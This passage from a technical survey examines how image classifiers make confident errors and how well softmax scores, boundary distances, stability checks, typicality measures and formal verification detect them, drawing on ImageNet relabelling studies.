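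Yousefzadeh compared the test images' distance to the boundary with their distance to the training data, measured to the convex hull of the training set. The hull contains every weighted average of training points whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. Every test image lay outside the hull, in both pixel space and feature space, so the network has to extrapolate to classify them. In feature space, though, the extrapolation is usually short, with 78.3% of the test images closer to the hull than to any boundary.

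Many of the remaining images were ambiguous. One shows a bird between parallel wires, and the image's features lie very close to a boundary and far from the hull. When Yousefzadeh removed the wires, the image moved away from the boundary and toward the hull. He proposes measuring ambiguity by the difference between the two distances, which is low for ambiguous images.

| Image | Distance to nearest boundary | Distance to convex hull | Difference |
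|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (first test image) | 2.546 | 0.508 | 2.04 |
| Bird with wires | 0.375 | 2.143 | −1.77 |
| Same bird, wires removed | 1.225 | 0.605 | 0.62 |

The bird example shows how a detail that people can ignore may bring an image close to a boundary. But in earlier psychological experiments, people had misclassified most of the images that Yousefzadeh found ambiguous, or had taken longer to classify them. The measure may therefore mainly find images that people also find unclear. He does not report how often the network misclassified the images with low values, so the study does not test whether the measure detects errors.

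Another of his results suggests that some errors are not caused by distance from the training data. He replaced each test image's features with the nearest point in the convex hull of the training data's features, and the network's accuracy did not change. No boundary separated a test image from its nearest point on the hull, so misclassified images kept their wrong labels.

Feature-space distance has a more basic limit as a detector of confident errors, because confidence and distance are closely linked there. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives bounds in both directions for a vision transformer with 768 features. Any image at least 5.07 from every boundary has a confidence of at least 90%. In the other direction, an image at distance δ from the nearest boundary satisfies

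confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9692 × δ))

This inequality follows from the feature-space distance formula and the two-class confidence formula if no two classes' weight rows differ by more than 0.9692.

For a prediction at 98% confidence, δ must be at least ln(49)/0.9692, or about 4.0. The average distance in this network is 5, so a 98%-confident error cannot be especially close to a boundary in its feature space. The near-boundary errors described earlier are close to a boundary in input space, where a tiny change to the image can move the features a long way. Distances between features do not measure this sensitivity.

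### Stability under small changes

Any proposed error detector has to beat the softmax score, which requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established this baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They showed that the score separates right from wrong predictions, but warned against reading it as a direct measure of confidence. Later evaluations, including a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, found that more elaborate scores rarely do better.

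One rival idea is that a confident error should be fragile. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) illustrates this with a correctly classified image and a misclassified one, both with softmax scores close to 1. The scores agree across transformed versions of the first image but not the second. The paper proposes training a second classifier to recognise errors from such differences.

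Kalita and Singh tested a simple form of this idea with their six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur. They define label stability as the share of changes that leave the label unchanged. Their consistency score is the mean of label stability and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes keep the label and the confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

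They first proved a limit on what label stability can reveal. Suppose the logit margin is γ. For the label to flip, a rival's logit must gain at least γ on the winner's. The most efficient way is for the winner's logit to fall by γ/2 and the rival's to rise by γ/2, while all other logits stay put. The list of changes in the logits then has length √((γ/2)² + (γ/2)²) = γ/√2. A flip therefore requires

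γ ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

With a margin of 4, the logits must move by at least 2.83 to flip the label. Whether it flips depends on the margin, which the original output already gives, and on how the logits move. Stability can therefore add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right predictions with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh found almost no difference in the size of the movement at equal margins.

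The detection results fit this explanation. On average over 16 combinations of network and data set, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the softmax score. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 90%, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing, while the consistency score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. Each run had only about 15 errors among 600 such predictions, so single runs are noisy, but the averages favour the margin.

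A related method, which averages the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image, did beat the original softmax score on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the probability that the label is right, whereas counting disagreements adds a noisier measure of that probability.

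### A statistical guarantee against flips

The inequality also leads to a cheap guarantee that a label will survive the six changes. Kalita and Singh call it a conformal no-flip certificate, after conformal prediction, a family of methods that draws guarantees from the ranks of past measurements. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of images from the same source as the images to be classified. No labels are needed.
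2. Apply the six changes to each image, record the largest movement of its logits and multiply by √2.
3. Choose an accepted risk, say 5%, and find the value that about 95% of these numbers do not exceed. With 1,000 images, it is the 951st smallest.
4. Certify a new image if its logit margin is larger than this value.

The probability that a new image is certified and still changes label under one of the six changes is then at most 5%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it exceeds the 951st smallest of the others at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the inequality implies that the image, if certified, keeps its label under all six changes.

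The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and the highest observed rate was 0.3%. At the 5% risk level, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, but the share ranged from 1.2% for one group of networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for another on a different data set. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, and the rest 82.6%.

This result is weaker than a formal certificate, which proves that a particular image keeps its label under every change in a stated set. The statistical version covers only the six changes, allows for exceptions, and can fail if new images come from a different source. It also addresses whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct, and about one in ninety certified predictions was wrong.

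### Distance to typical examples

Other detectors compare an image's features with those of images that the network classified correctly. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features lie from the centre of its predicted class. Misclassified images were farther from the centre on average, but distance was worse than the softmax score at separating errors from correct predictions (AUROC 0.822 versus 0.923). The difference was largest among the predictions ranked most reliable, where errors matter most. The top 5,000 included 8 errors when ranked by softmax score and 48 when ranked by distance.

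Combining the distance with softmax and entropy gave an AUROC of 0.881, lower than either confidence score alone. Gogulapati suggests that the useful part of the distance overlaps with confidence and the rest is noise that reorders the many predictions with scores near 1, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati used labelled images to look for thresholds at which, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy rule accepted 846 with 15 errors, and the upper limit on its error rate was 4.03%. With only 250, the softmax and entropy rules still met the target and accepted about 71% of the test images, but no distance threshold met the target.

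Distance to a class centre differs from distance to the boundary. A photograph of an unusual cat may lie far from the centre of "cat" but also far from every other class. Gogulapati's result comes from one training run and one simple distance measure, so it does not rule out better measures of the same kind.

Shin and Kim ask what information a better measure could add to the softmax score. The score is a single number, so at any point in feature space it changes fastest in one direction, and small movements at right angles to that direction leave it almost unchanged. In a network with 768 features, an image can therefore shift slightly in any of 767 other independent directions, and become unusual in that way, while getting almost the same confidence.

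Their detector measures how typical an image is of its predicted class in the directions that matter least for telling classes apart. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

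score = w × ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile)

The weight w comes from validation data and was between 0.70 and 0.95. With w = 0.9, if two images both have a softmax percentile of 0.50 but typicalities of 0.50 and 0.01, their combined scores are −0.69 and −1.08. The less typical image gets the same score as an image with a typicality of 0.50 and a softmax percentile of only 0.32.

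The combined score matched or beat softmax on 379 of 385 sets of altered or unusual images, but the gains were small. They were largest for the network whose softmax scores ranked errors worst, where the average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841. Shin and Kim explain that a larger gain is hard to get because softmax already contains most of the information about how well the classes are separated. Comparing an image only with its predicted class raises the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the typicality score is used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it is combined with softmax.

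They also tested fDBD, a method that Liu and Qin published in 2024 for detecting images unlike the training data. It uses decision boundaries in feature space, so it is the closest to a boundary measurement in these comparisons. It did worse than softmax on the ImageNet networks and slightly better on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The table shows one network of each kind. Each row compares both scores on the same images, but the images differ between studies.

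| Signal | Study | AUROC | AUROC of softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Kalita and Singh | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| Consistency score | Kalita and Singh | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Label stability | Kalita and Singh | 0.700 | 0.876 |
| Distance to class centre | Gogulapati | 0.822 | 0.923 |
| fDBD, ImageNet network (ConvNeXt) | Shin and Kim | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| fDBD, CIFAR-100 network (ResNet-18) | Shin and Kim | 0.801 | 0.792 |
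| Typicality with softmax, ConvNeXt | Shin and Kim | 0.858 | 0.853 |

### Whether these results refute the earlier claim

In the 2026 results, softmax identifies mistakes fairly well on a range of current networks, which contradicts the claim that it cannot. The alternatives that need little compute mostly do worse or add little. The results don't show whether distance to the boundary in pixel space would do better, because neither mild changes to an image nor distances between features measure that distance.

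Researchers could settle the question by computing pixel-space distances for a modern network's right and wrong predictions, then comparing the AUROC of distance and softmax among the confident predictions. These distances would be upper bounds, but ranking predictions does not require exact values. The tools exist, but Paiton and colleagues measured only correctly classified images, and Mickisch and colleagues compared only averages.

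The advantage seen on MNIST may not carry over. If nearly all of an ordinary network's correct predictions also lie close to a boundary in pixel space, distance can identify errors only if the errors lie even closer. Correct predictions tend to be farther from the boundary in adversarially trained networks, but Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin usually ranks images in these networks much as boundary distance does, so distance may add little to the margin.

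Confident errors caused by small, deliberate changes to an image are known to lie near a boundary. Kalita and Singh attacked a classifier by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. If such an attack turns a correct label into a wrong one, the attacked image must lie within 2/255 of a boundary. On a mix of original and attacked images, the softmax score ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.32, worse than guessing, because the attack had raised confidence in the wrong classes. The consistency score reached 0.87. Kalita and Singh also designed a stronger attack, meant to keep the label stable under the six changes as well as cause errors, but its success rate at a limit of 4/255 fell from 98% to 6%.

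The consistency score also beat the logit margin on CIFAR-10 images with random noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. The best single check was to blur the image, which removes some of the noise and often changes a label that depended on it. But a detector that combined stability with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images unless its training data included labelled examples of similar noise.

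Errors near the boundary can therefore be easy to detect when something has pushed the image across it and a mild change can undo the push. Natural errors involve no such push, because the original photograph is already on the wrong side. This may be why measuring stability under the same changes helps so little in detecting confident errors on clean images.

### Stable but wrong

The retinal scans in Kalita and Singh's study show how stable natural errors can be. The task is to sort the scans into three diseases and a normal class. One network, a ResNet-18, classified only 62.9% of them correctly, yet it kept its label in 91.3% of the checks. The checks used six image changes, but the rotation was too slight to alter these small scans, so only five tested anything. The network recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong labels for them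 were as stable as any others.

Part of the cause was that 47.2% of the training scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding ln(test share / training share) to each class's logit. This raised the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowered the normal one by 0.64, a relative shift of about 1.77. Their networks then recognised 53% of drusen scans on average, up from 14%.

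The correction gives a rough idea of how far into the wrong region these errors lay. It can relabel a drusen scan from "normal" to "drusen" only if the drusen logit was less than 1.77 below the normal logit, which limits the original confidence to about 86%. Many of the stable errors were therefore not especially confident. But nearly half of the drusen scans still had the wrong label after the correction, and some of those may lie far from the boundary. Kalita and Singh did not measure their boundary distances, so this is unconfirmed.

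Boundary distance can help detect an error near the boundary if most correct predictions lie farther away, and the class across the nearest boundary may then also be the right label. It can't help detect deep errors, because a large distance normally counts as evidence that a prediction is right. A detector based on distance would therefore rate deep errors as more reliable than many correct predictions. A typicality score may still detect a deep error if the image's features are unusual for the predicted class. Shin and Kim suggest adding boundary distance to detect errors whose features look typical of the wrong class, but this would help only if those images also lie near a boundary in pixel space.

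If a misclassified image is both typical of the wrong class and far from every boundary, neither measurement distinguishes the error from a correct prediction. Finding such errors requires correct labels from outside the network. Kalita and Singh recommend checking the balance of the training data and the accuracy for each class when a network makes many stable errors. In the retinal data, the accuracy for each class shows that the network missed 88% of the drusen scans, a problem that the stability of individual predictions had hidden.

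## Why classifiers make confident errors on images that are clear to people

Some apparent classifier errors are problems with the labels. The recorded label may be wrong, or it may name only one of several objects in the image. Researchers have to remove these cases before they can explain the real errors.

### How many mistakes are real

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights, made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Experts had previously listed all the classes they considered acceptable for each image, and in 676 cases the network's prediction was not on the list. A panel of five checked these predictions against class definitions, other images of the class and web searches. In one case, the network had predicted a taxi, though the only hint was the car's yellow colour. The panel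 identified the city from a bridge in the background, found photographs of the city's taxis and accepted the prediction.

In 298 of the 676 cases, the panel judged the prediction correct or unclear, or the original label faulty. It sorted the remaining 378 errors into four types:

| Type of error | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | "sundial" for a wall clock | 242 |
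| Object has no class of its own | "hamster" for a chinchilla | 54 |
| Spurious correlation | "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a screen but no computer | 52 |
| Unusual example of its class | "hamper" for an odd-looking stove | 30 |

The panel rated 155 of these errors as major, meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. In one, pieces of dough were labeled "jigsaw puzzle". Major errors are the closest match to this section's subject, confident errors on clear images, and they affect fewer than 0.8% of the 20,000 images. The 155 include errors made at every level of confidence, so fewer were confident.

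Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned this kind of review into a program and ran it on 962 models. The program goes through possible explanations from the mildest to the most serious and stops at the first that fits:

1. The predicted class includes the labelled one, or names another object in the image.
2. The predicted class and a correct class belong to the same group of similar classes, such as French horn and cornet. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
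3. The image shows an object that resembles the predicted class but has no ImageNet class.
4. The image is on the panel's list of unusual examples.
5. The predicted class and a correct class often appear together in other images, which suggests a spurious correlation.

Errors that fit none of these categories count as model failures. Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. More accurate models made fewer errors and milder ones, since a smaller share of their real errors were model failures.

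The program is less reliable at identifying errors caused by spurious correlations than at identifying other types of error. It recognised only seven of the 52 ViT-3B errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations. Peychev and colleagues estimate that these correlations explain up to 15% of the errors that the best models make on man-made objects, but this figure is rough.

### What newer labels show

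In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually test their networks. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that a person notices at once. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including "pier" for an obvious suspension bridge. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes.

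Correcting the labels barely changed the measured accuracy of EVA-02, one of the most accurate networks trained on ImageNet's labels. It rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of the reason is that EVA-02 repeated the data set's mistake on at least 33% of the 4,150 images whose original label was wrong. This follows from the published figures. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,943 of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. On the images whose original label was valid, it named a correct object about 42,571 times, so at least 1,372 of its matches must come from the mislabeled images.

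The training labels may contain the same kinds of mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set, each with a different label. They could check 331 of the training copies against the lists of acceptable classes, and 112 of these had a label that was not on the list. A network trained on such labels can confidently repeat their errors on a clear image.

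In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to examine images that many networks misclassify. All 66 classifiers in one family got the same 1,892 validation images wrong. Among the 1,833 with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 204, or 11%, had a correct label, showed a single object and received no valid prediction from any of the 66 networks.

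The explanation is that all 66 networks predicted a class other than the recorded label for about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, but for under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Guo also ranked images by the average probability that the networks gave to the recorded label. Among the lowest-ranked images, in a group about as large as the one for which no network had predicted the recorded label, 58% were wrongly labelled. When many networks give a label very low probability, the label is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

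The new labels are also open to revision. For 14% of images, they differ from an earlier relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), on whether the original label is right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues showed annotators difficult images for which GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, gave a different answer from the new labels. Without knowing which answer came from the model, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

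### Training keeps raising the logits

The way networks are trained helps explain why errors come with high confidence, though not why they occur. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln(probability of the correct class). With two classes and a correctly classified image, this equals

loss = ln(1 + e^(−logit margin))

The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, so training can still reduce it after the network has classified every training image correctly. The simplest way to reduce it is to enlarge the weights of the last layer, which raises confidence without moving any boundary, as in the earlier doubling example. This also makes errors on new images more confident. If the margins double, the confidence of an error with a margin of 2 rises from 88% to 98%. Weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights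 to the loss, limits this growth.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) became a standard reference for overconfidence in neural networks, but later results are more mixed. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest models at the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding image filters used in older designs. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference. Hekler and colleagues (2025) even found some recent networks to be underconfident.

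When a classifier assigns higher confidence to an error than to many correct predictions, the misclassified image must have features that resemble those of the wrong class. Larger weights can't explain this difference, because they raise confidence in both errors and correct predictions.

### Confidence far from the training data

A different mechanism produces high confidence on inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence close to 1.

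The proof follows an input x as a growing factor β multiplies it. The points βx form a ray that starts at the origin and never ends. The network divides the input space into a finite number of linear regions. Each region is convex, so the ray crosses it in at most one unbroken stretch. A finite number of stretches can cover an endless ray only if one of them is endless too. Beyond some value of β, the input therefore stays in a single region, where the logits are

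z = β(Vx) + a

Here V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. Both are fixed within the region. The gap between classes k and r is

z_k − z_r = β(V_k − V_r) · x + (a_k − a_r)

The first term grows in proportion to β, while the second stays constant. If class k has the largest value of V_k · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit as β increases, and its softmax score approaches 1.

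The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest value. Hein and colleagues assume that no region's table V contains two identical rows, which they consider a very weak assumption for a normally trained network. Under this assumption, ties occur only for a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits in the endless region is 0.5β − 3. The confidence is 88% at β = 10, 98% at β = 14 and 99.97% at β = 22. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. If it halves all logits, the confidence reaches 98% at β = 22 instead of β = 14.

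Not every kind of classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, each training point x_l contributes to the logits in proportion to e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), which fades quickly with distance. Far from all training points, every logit is close to zero and the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

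r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the contributions of the training points differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, all probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any distance above about 2.16.

The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how bright an image can be. It also does little to explain errors on clear photographs of familiar objects, which are not far from the training data in this sense. As described earlier, misclassified images kept their wrong labels when Yousefzadeh replaced their features with the nearest point in the training data's convex hull. The mechanism is more relevant to inputs from outside the task. For example, Yousefzadeh mentions that an object classifier may label a liver scan "airplane" with 100% confidence.

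Hein and colleagues also propose a training method for such inputs. Half of the images in each training step are noise, and the network learns to give all classes equal probability on them. With this training alone, the network was still highly confident on images close to the noise images. A stronger version therefore searches for the most confident prediction within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains the network to lower that confidence. This version reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar. The method does not target errors on clear images of the network's own classes.

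### Backgrounds and other accompanying cues

Objects often appear in typical surroundings, and a network can learn the surroundings along with the object. Suppose the gap between "ox" and the next class is 3 for the shape of an ox, plus 3 for a pasture, minus a constant 2. If only two classes matter, an ox on a pasture has a gap of 4 and a confidence of 98%, while an ox on a beach has a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%. If a pasture fills the image and counts double, the gap is 4 even without an ox. Training does little to prevent this if nearly every ox in the training data stands on grass, because the grass then helps the network reduce its loss.

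Peychev and colleagues cite several studies in which networks predicted "ox" for a bare pasture or "camel" for a cow in a desert. One of these studies, by Neuhaus and colleagues in 2022, systematically searched ImageNet networks for spurious cues. A class's logit is a sum with one term for each feature, and the researchers split these terms into a few recurring patterns. They then had people look at the images in which each pattern was strongest. If these images shared something other than the object, the pattern marked a possible spurious cue. Graffiti was one such cue for "freight car".

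Vasudevan and colleagues searched the training data for the origin of ViT-3B's spurious errors. The network labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. The setting is therefore a plausible cause, but a proper test would change the setting and keep the hammer the same.

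Volkov and colleagues removed much of the context by cropping each image tightly around its largest object. EVA-02's accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for Gemma 4, a language model that accepts images. The loss of context probably accounts for only part of EVA-02's drop. Tight crops look different from the whole photographs on which EVA-02 was trained, and they allow only one correct answer, whereas any of several objects can count as correct in the full image.

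ImageNet-A, a 2021 collection by Hendrycks and colleagues, shows that classifiers can misclassify many unaltered photographs of single objects. Its 7,500 images cover 200 ImageNet classes, chosen to limit overlap and confusion between similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept web images that ResNet-50 networks misclassified in ten different crops, and annotators then selected clear images of a single object. Peychev and colleagues describe the errors on these images as highly confident. The images are also among those on which Shin and Kim's typicality score helps most. The collection does not show that backgrounds cause the errors.

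Some ImageNet-A labels are also wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate a minimum from the 3,541 images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agree. The models' shared answer contradicted the label on 14.8% of these images. For the same classes in the original data set, their shared answer was wrong only 2.57% of the time. If it is wrong no more often on ImageNet-A, at least 12.2% of the 3,541 images, or about 433, have a wrong label. This assumption is doubtful because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images to be difficult for a network. However, a human check by Guo gave a similar result. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 ImageNet-A images the annotator could judge, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. Most classifier errors on ImageNet-A therefore appear to be real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels.

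### Changes that people notice and networks ignore

A network can also make a confident error because it is insensitive to something that people consider decisive. As in feature space, small changes to an image in most directions barely affect the confidence, because the probabilities of a ten-class network depend on only nine logit gaps. For a CIFAR-10 image, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent directions leave all ten probabilities unchanged to first order.

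Much of this insensitivity is useful, because a cat is still a cat in dimmer light. It becomes harmful when it extends to the details people use to tell two classes apart. The cross-entropy loss does not prevent this. If one cue is enough to separate the training images of two classes, training puts little pressure on the network to learn a second, even one that people rely on.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) named this problem excessive invariance. They used networks that they could run backwards, from the numbers in the final layer to an image. They combined the logits of one image with all the other final-layer numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second image to people but had exactly the logits of the first, so the network gave it the first image's label with the same confidence.

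Ordinary networks can't be run backwards like this, but they also map different images to the same features. Yousefzadeh points out that pooling layers make this unavoidable. A layer that averages neighbouring values, for example, gives the same result for many different arrangements of them.

Excessive invariance may explain some of the deep errors described earlier. If the network ignores whatever distinguishes an image from the wrong class, the image's logits and features will look typical of that class. The nearest boundary may also be far away, since changes that matter to a person barely affect the logits.

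### Why the nearest boundary crossing looks like noise

The closest flip point usually looks the same as the original image, so it doesn't show what the network has overlooked. This was true of the ship that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network labelled as a plane. The images look alike because a search for the shortest change tends to make tiny adjustments to very many pixels.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one of them alters the logit gap at a rate of only 0.01, with a sign that varies irregularly from value to value. The gradient then has length 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, so by the first-order formula a gap of 4 closes at a distance of about 1.03. Each value changes by only 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The pattern of changes follows the irregular signs, so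 it looks like noise when magnified.

Now suppose someone brightens a patch of 50 × 50 pixels by 0.5. The change is easy to see and has a length of about 43. But it raises the gap through some values and lowers it through others, so the effects mostly cancel. The typical total is 0.01 × 0.5 × √7,500, or about 0.4, which is a tenth of the effect of the invisible change. The same network can therefore be far too sensitive to some changes and barely respond to others.

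Adversarial training aims to stop the network from reacting to such patterns. If it succeeds, the smallest change that flips the label is larger and tends to alter shapes or textures that people can recognise, so the nearest crossing of the decision boundary is more meaningful.

Researchers can also restrict the search to images that look natural. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, researchers can push the image toward one that the classifier would label differently, while keeping it similar to the original photograph. This produces a counterfactual image, a natural-looking variant that gets a different label. If the label changes from "ox" to "cow" when only the pasture changes, the classifier was relying on the pasture.

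A generated image that flips the label can still mislead. The generator may change several things at once or be unable to produce the variant that would reveal the cause. The image's distance from the original is also a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary, because much smaller changes that look like noise may flip the label too.

### Comparing the errors of people and networks

Vasudevan and colleagues compared two networks with the most accurate of five human experts on 1,000 images. The second network, Greedy Soups, averages the weights of several trained networks. The table gives the share of images for which each named an acceptable class.

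| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human expert | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The person fell behind mostly on organisms, where the task often requires telling similar breeds or species apart. On objects, the scores of the person and Greedy Soups differ by about one image. But a person and a network with equal accuracy can still make different errors. For example, the person may fail on a rare lizard while the network fails on a ball of dough.

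Error consistency measures whether two classifiers fail on the same images. If their accuracies are p and q, they would agree by chance on being right or wrong in a share e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. If they actually agree in a share c of cases, their error consistency is

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 0 means that two classifiers' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same images. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured κ for people and convolutional networks on a 16-class version of ImageNet. The networks made very similar errors to one another, but their consistency with people was only slightly above chance.

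Mayo and colleagues (2023) flashed images for different lengths of time and recorded how long people needed to see each one to recognise the object. Network accuracy fell steeply on images that required longer viewing, while people stayed accurate if they had enough time. Networks still make errors on images that people recognise at a glance, but less often than a collection like ImageNet-A might suggest.

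### Whether scale removes these errors

One view is that larger networks and more training data will gradually eliminate errors on clear images. Two studies support it. Among the 962 models that Peychev and colleagues analysed, those with more training data had a smaller share of unexplained failures than others with the same accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made a major error. Most of the older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, classify only 10 to 25 of these correctly, while a version of CoCa, a 2022 network trained on images with text, classifies 42 correctly.

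Other results suggest that a better network also makes new errors. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes but made 170 new ones on images that ViT-3B had classified correctly. The panel accepted many of these new predictions as correct, but at least 78 of the 170 were real errors. Both networks made about the same mix of error types, but because their accuracy was similar, a modest shift in the mix would be hard to detect.

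The worst errors seem to be specific to individual networks. ViT-3B made 155 major errors, but at most 16 images caused major errors in all four networks. The network that correctly classified the most of the 68 difficult images was the least accurate of the four overall, and it was never trained on ImageNet's labels.

Language models that accept images show this change in errors more clearly. The table gives accuracy on images that Volkov and colleagues' annotators judged to show a single class. EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 were trained on ImageNet's labels, while SigLIP2-g was trained on pairs of images and text.

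| Model | Original label right | Original label wrong | Drawings, toys and similar | Text needed to identify the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93.8% | 36.7% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 94.2% | 42.6% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% | 75.6% | 87.3% |

GPT-5.4 does worst on images whose original label was right and best on those whose label was wrong. It reads text in images better than EfficientNetV2, and its accuracy on drawings and toys falls less below its average than EfficientNetV2's does. Part of its advantage on wrongly labelled images may come from the annotators having seen predictions from related models. Some of its errors may also come from how it words its answers. Kisel and colleagues found that such models sometimes name a class that is not on the list, and that matching these answers to the nearest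 listed class raised GPT-4o's accuracy by one percentage point.

These comparisons concern accuracy. Confidence is harder to compare because a language model outputs its answer as text and does not automatically produce a softmax score over the thousand classes, so the usual definition of a confident error does not directly apply.

To test more strictly how much scale has helped, Guo took images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both independent relabellings agree show only the labelled class. He then tested 36 other models, most trained on image-text pairs and the rest on very large image collections. They correctly classified 44% of these images and 45% of 265 images selected in the same way from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set. Larger and differently trained models thus correct many of the older networks' errors, but more than half of their predictions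 on these images are still wrong.

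## What formal verification can prove about a classification

Searching for flip points gives an upper bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no flip point lies within some radius of the image.

Formal verification can prove a property called local robustness. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call a classifier locally robust at an image x with radius r if it gives the same label to every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. This means the ball of radius r around x contains no flip point. A proof of local robustness is a certificate, and r is its certified radius. If the certified radius is 0.10 and a search has found a flip point at distance 0.16 from x, the distance from x to the boundary is between 0.10 and 0.16.

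The shape of the "ball" depends on how we measure length. It is round if we use Euclidean length, but if we use the largest change to any single value, it is a box in which every pixel value can move independently by up to r. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of a box of radius 2/255 are at a Euclidean distance of 0.43 from the image, so certifying the box is very different from certifying a round ball of the same radius.

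### Bounding the outputs and splitting cases

The most direct route to a proof is to calculate how far the logits can move while the input stays in the allowed set.

Suppose an image can move by an amount t between −1 and 1, and the gap between the winning logit and its only rival is 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). The label is safe if this gap stays positive. The gap never falls below 0.5, because one ReLU is zero whenever the other is positive. Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, does not prove this. It keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity, which loses the fact that both ReLUs depend on t. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method's lower bound on the gap is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

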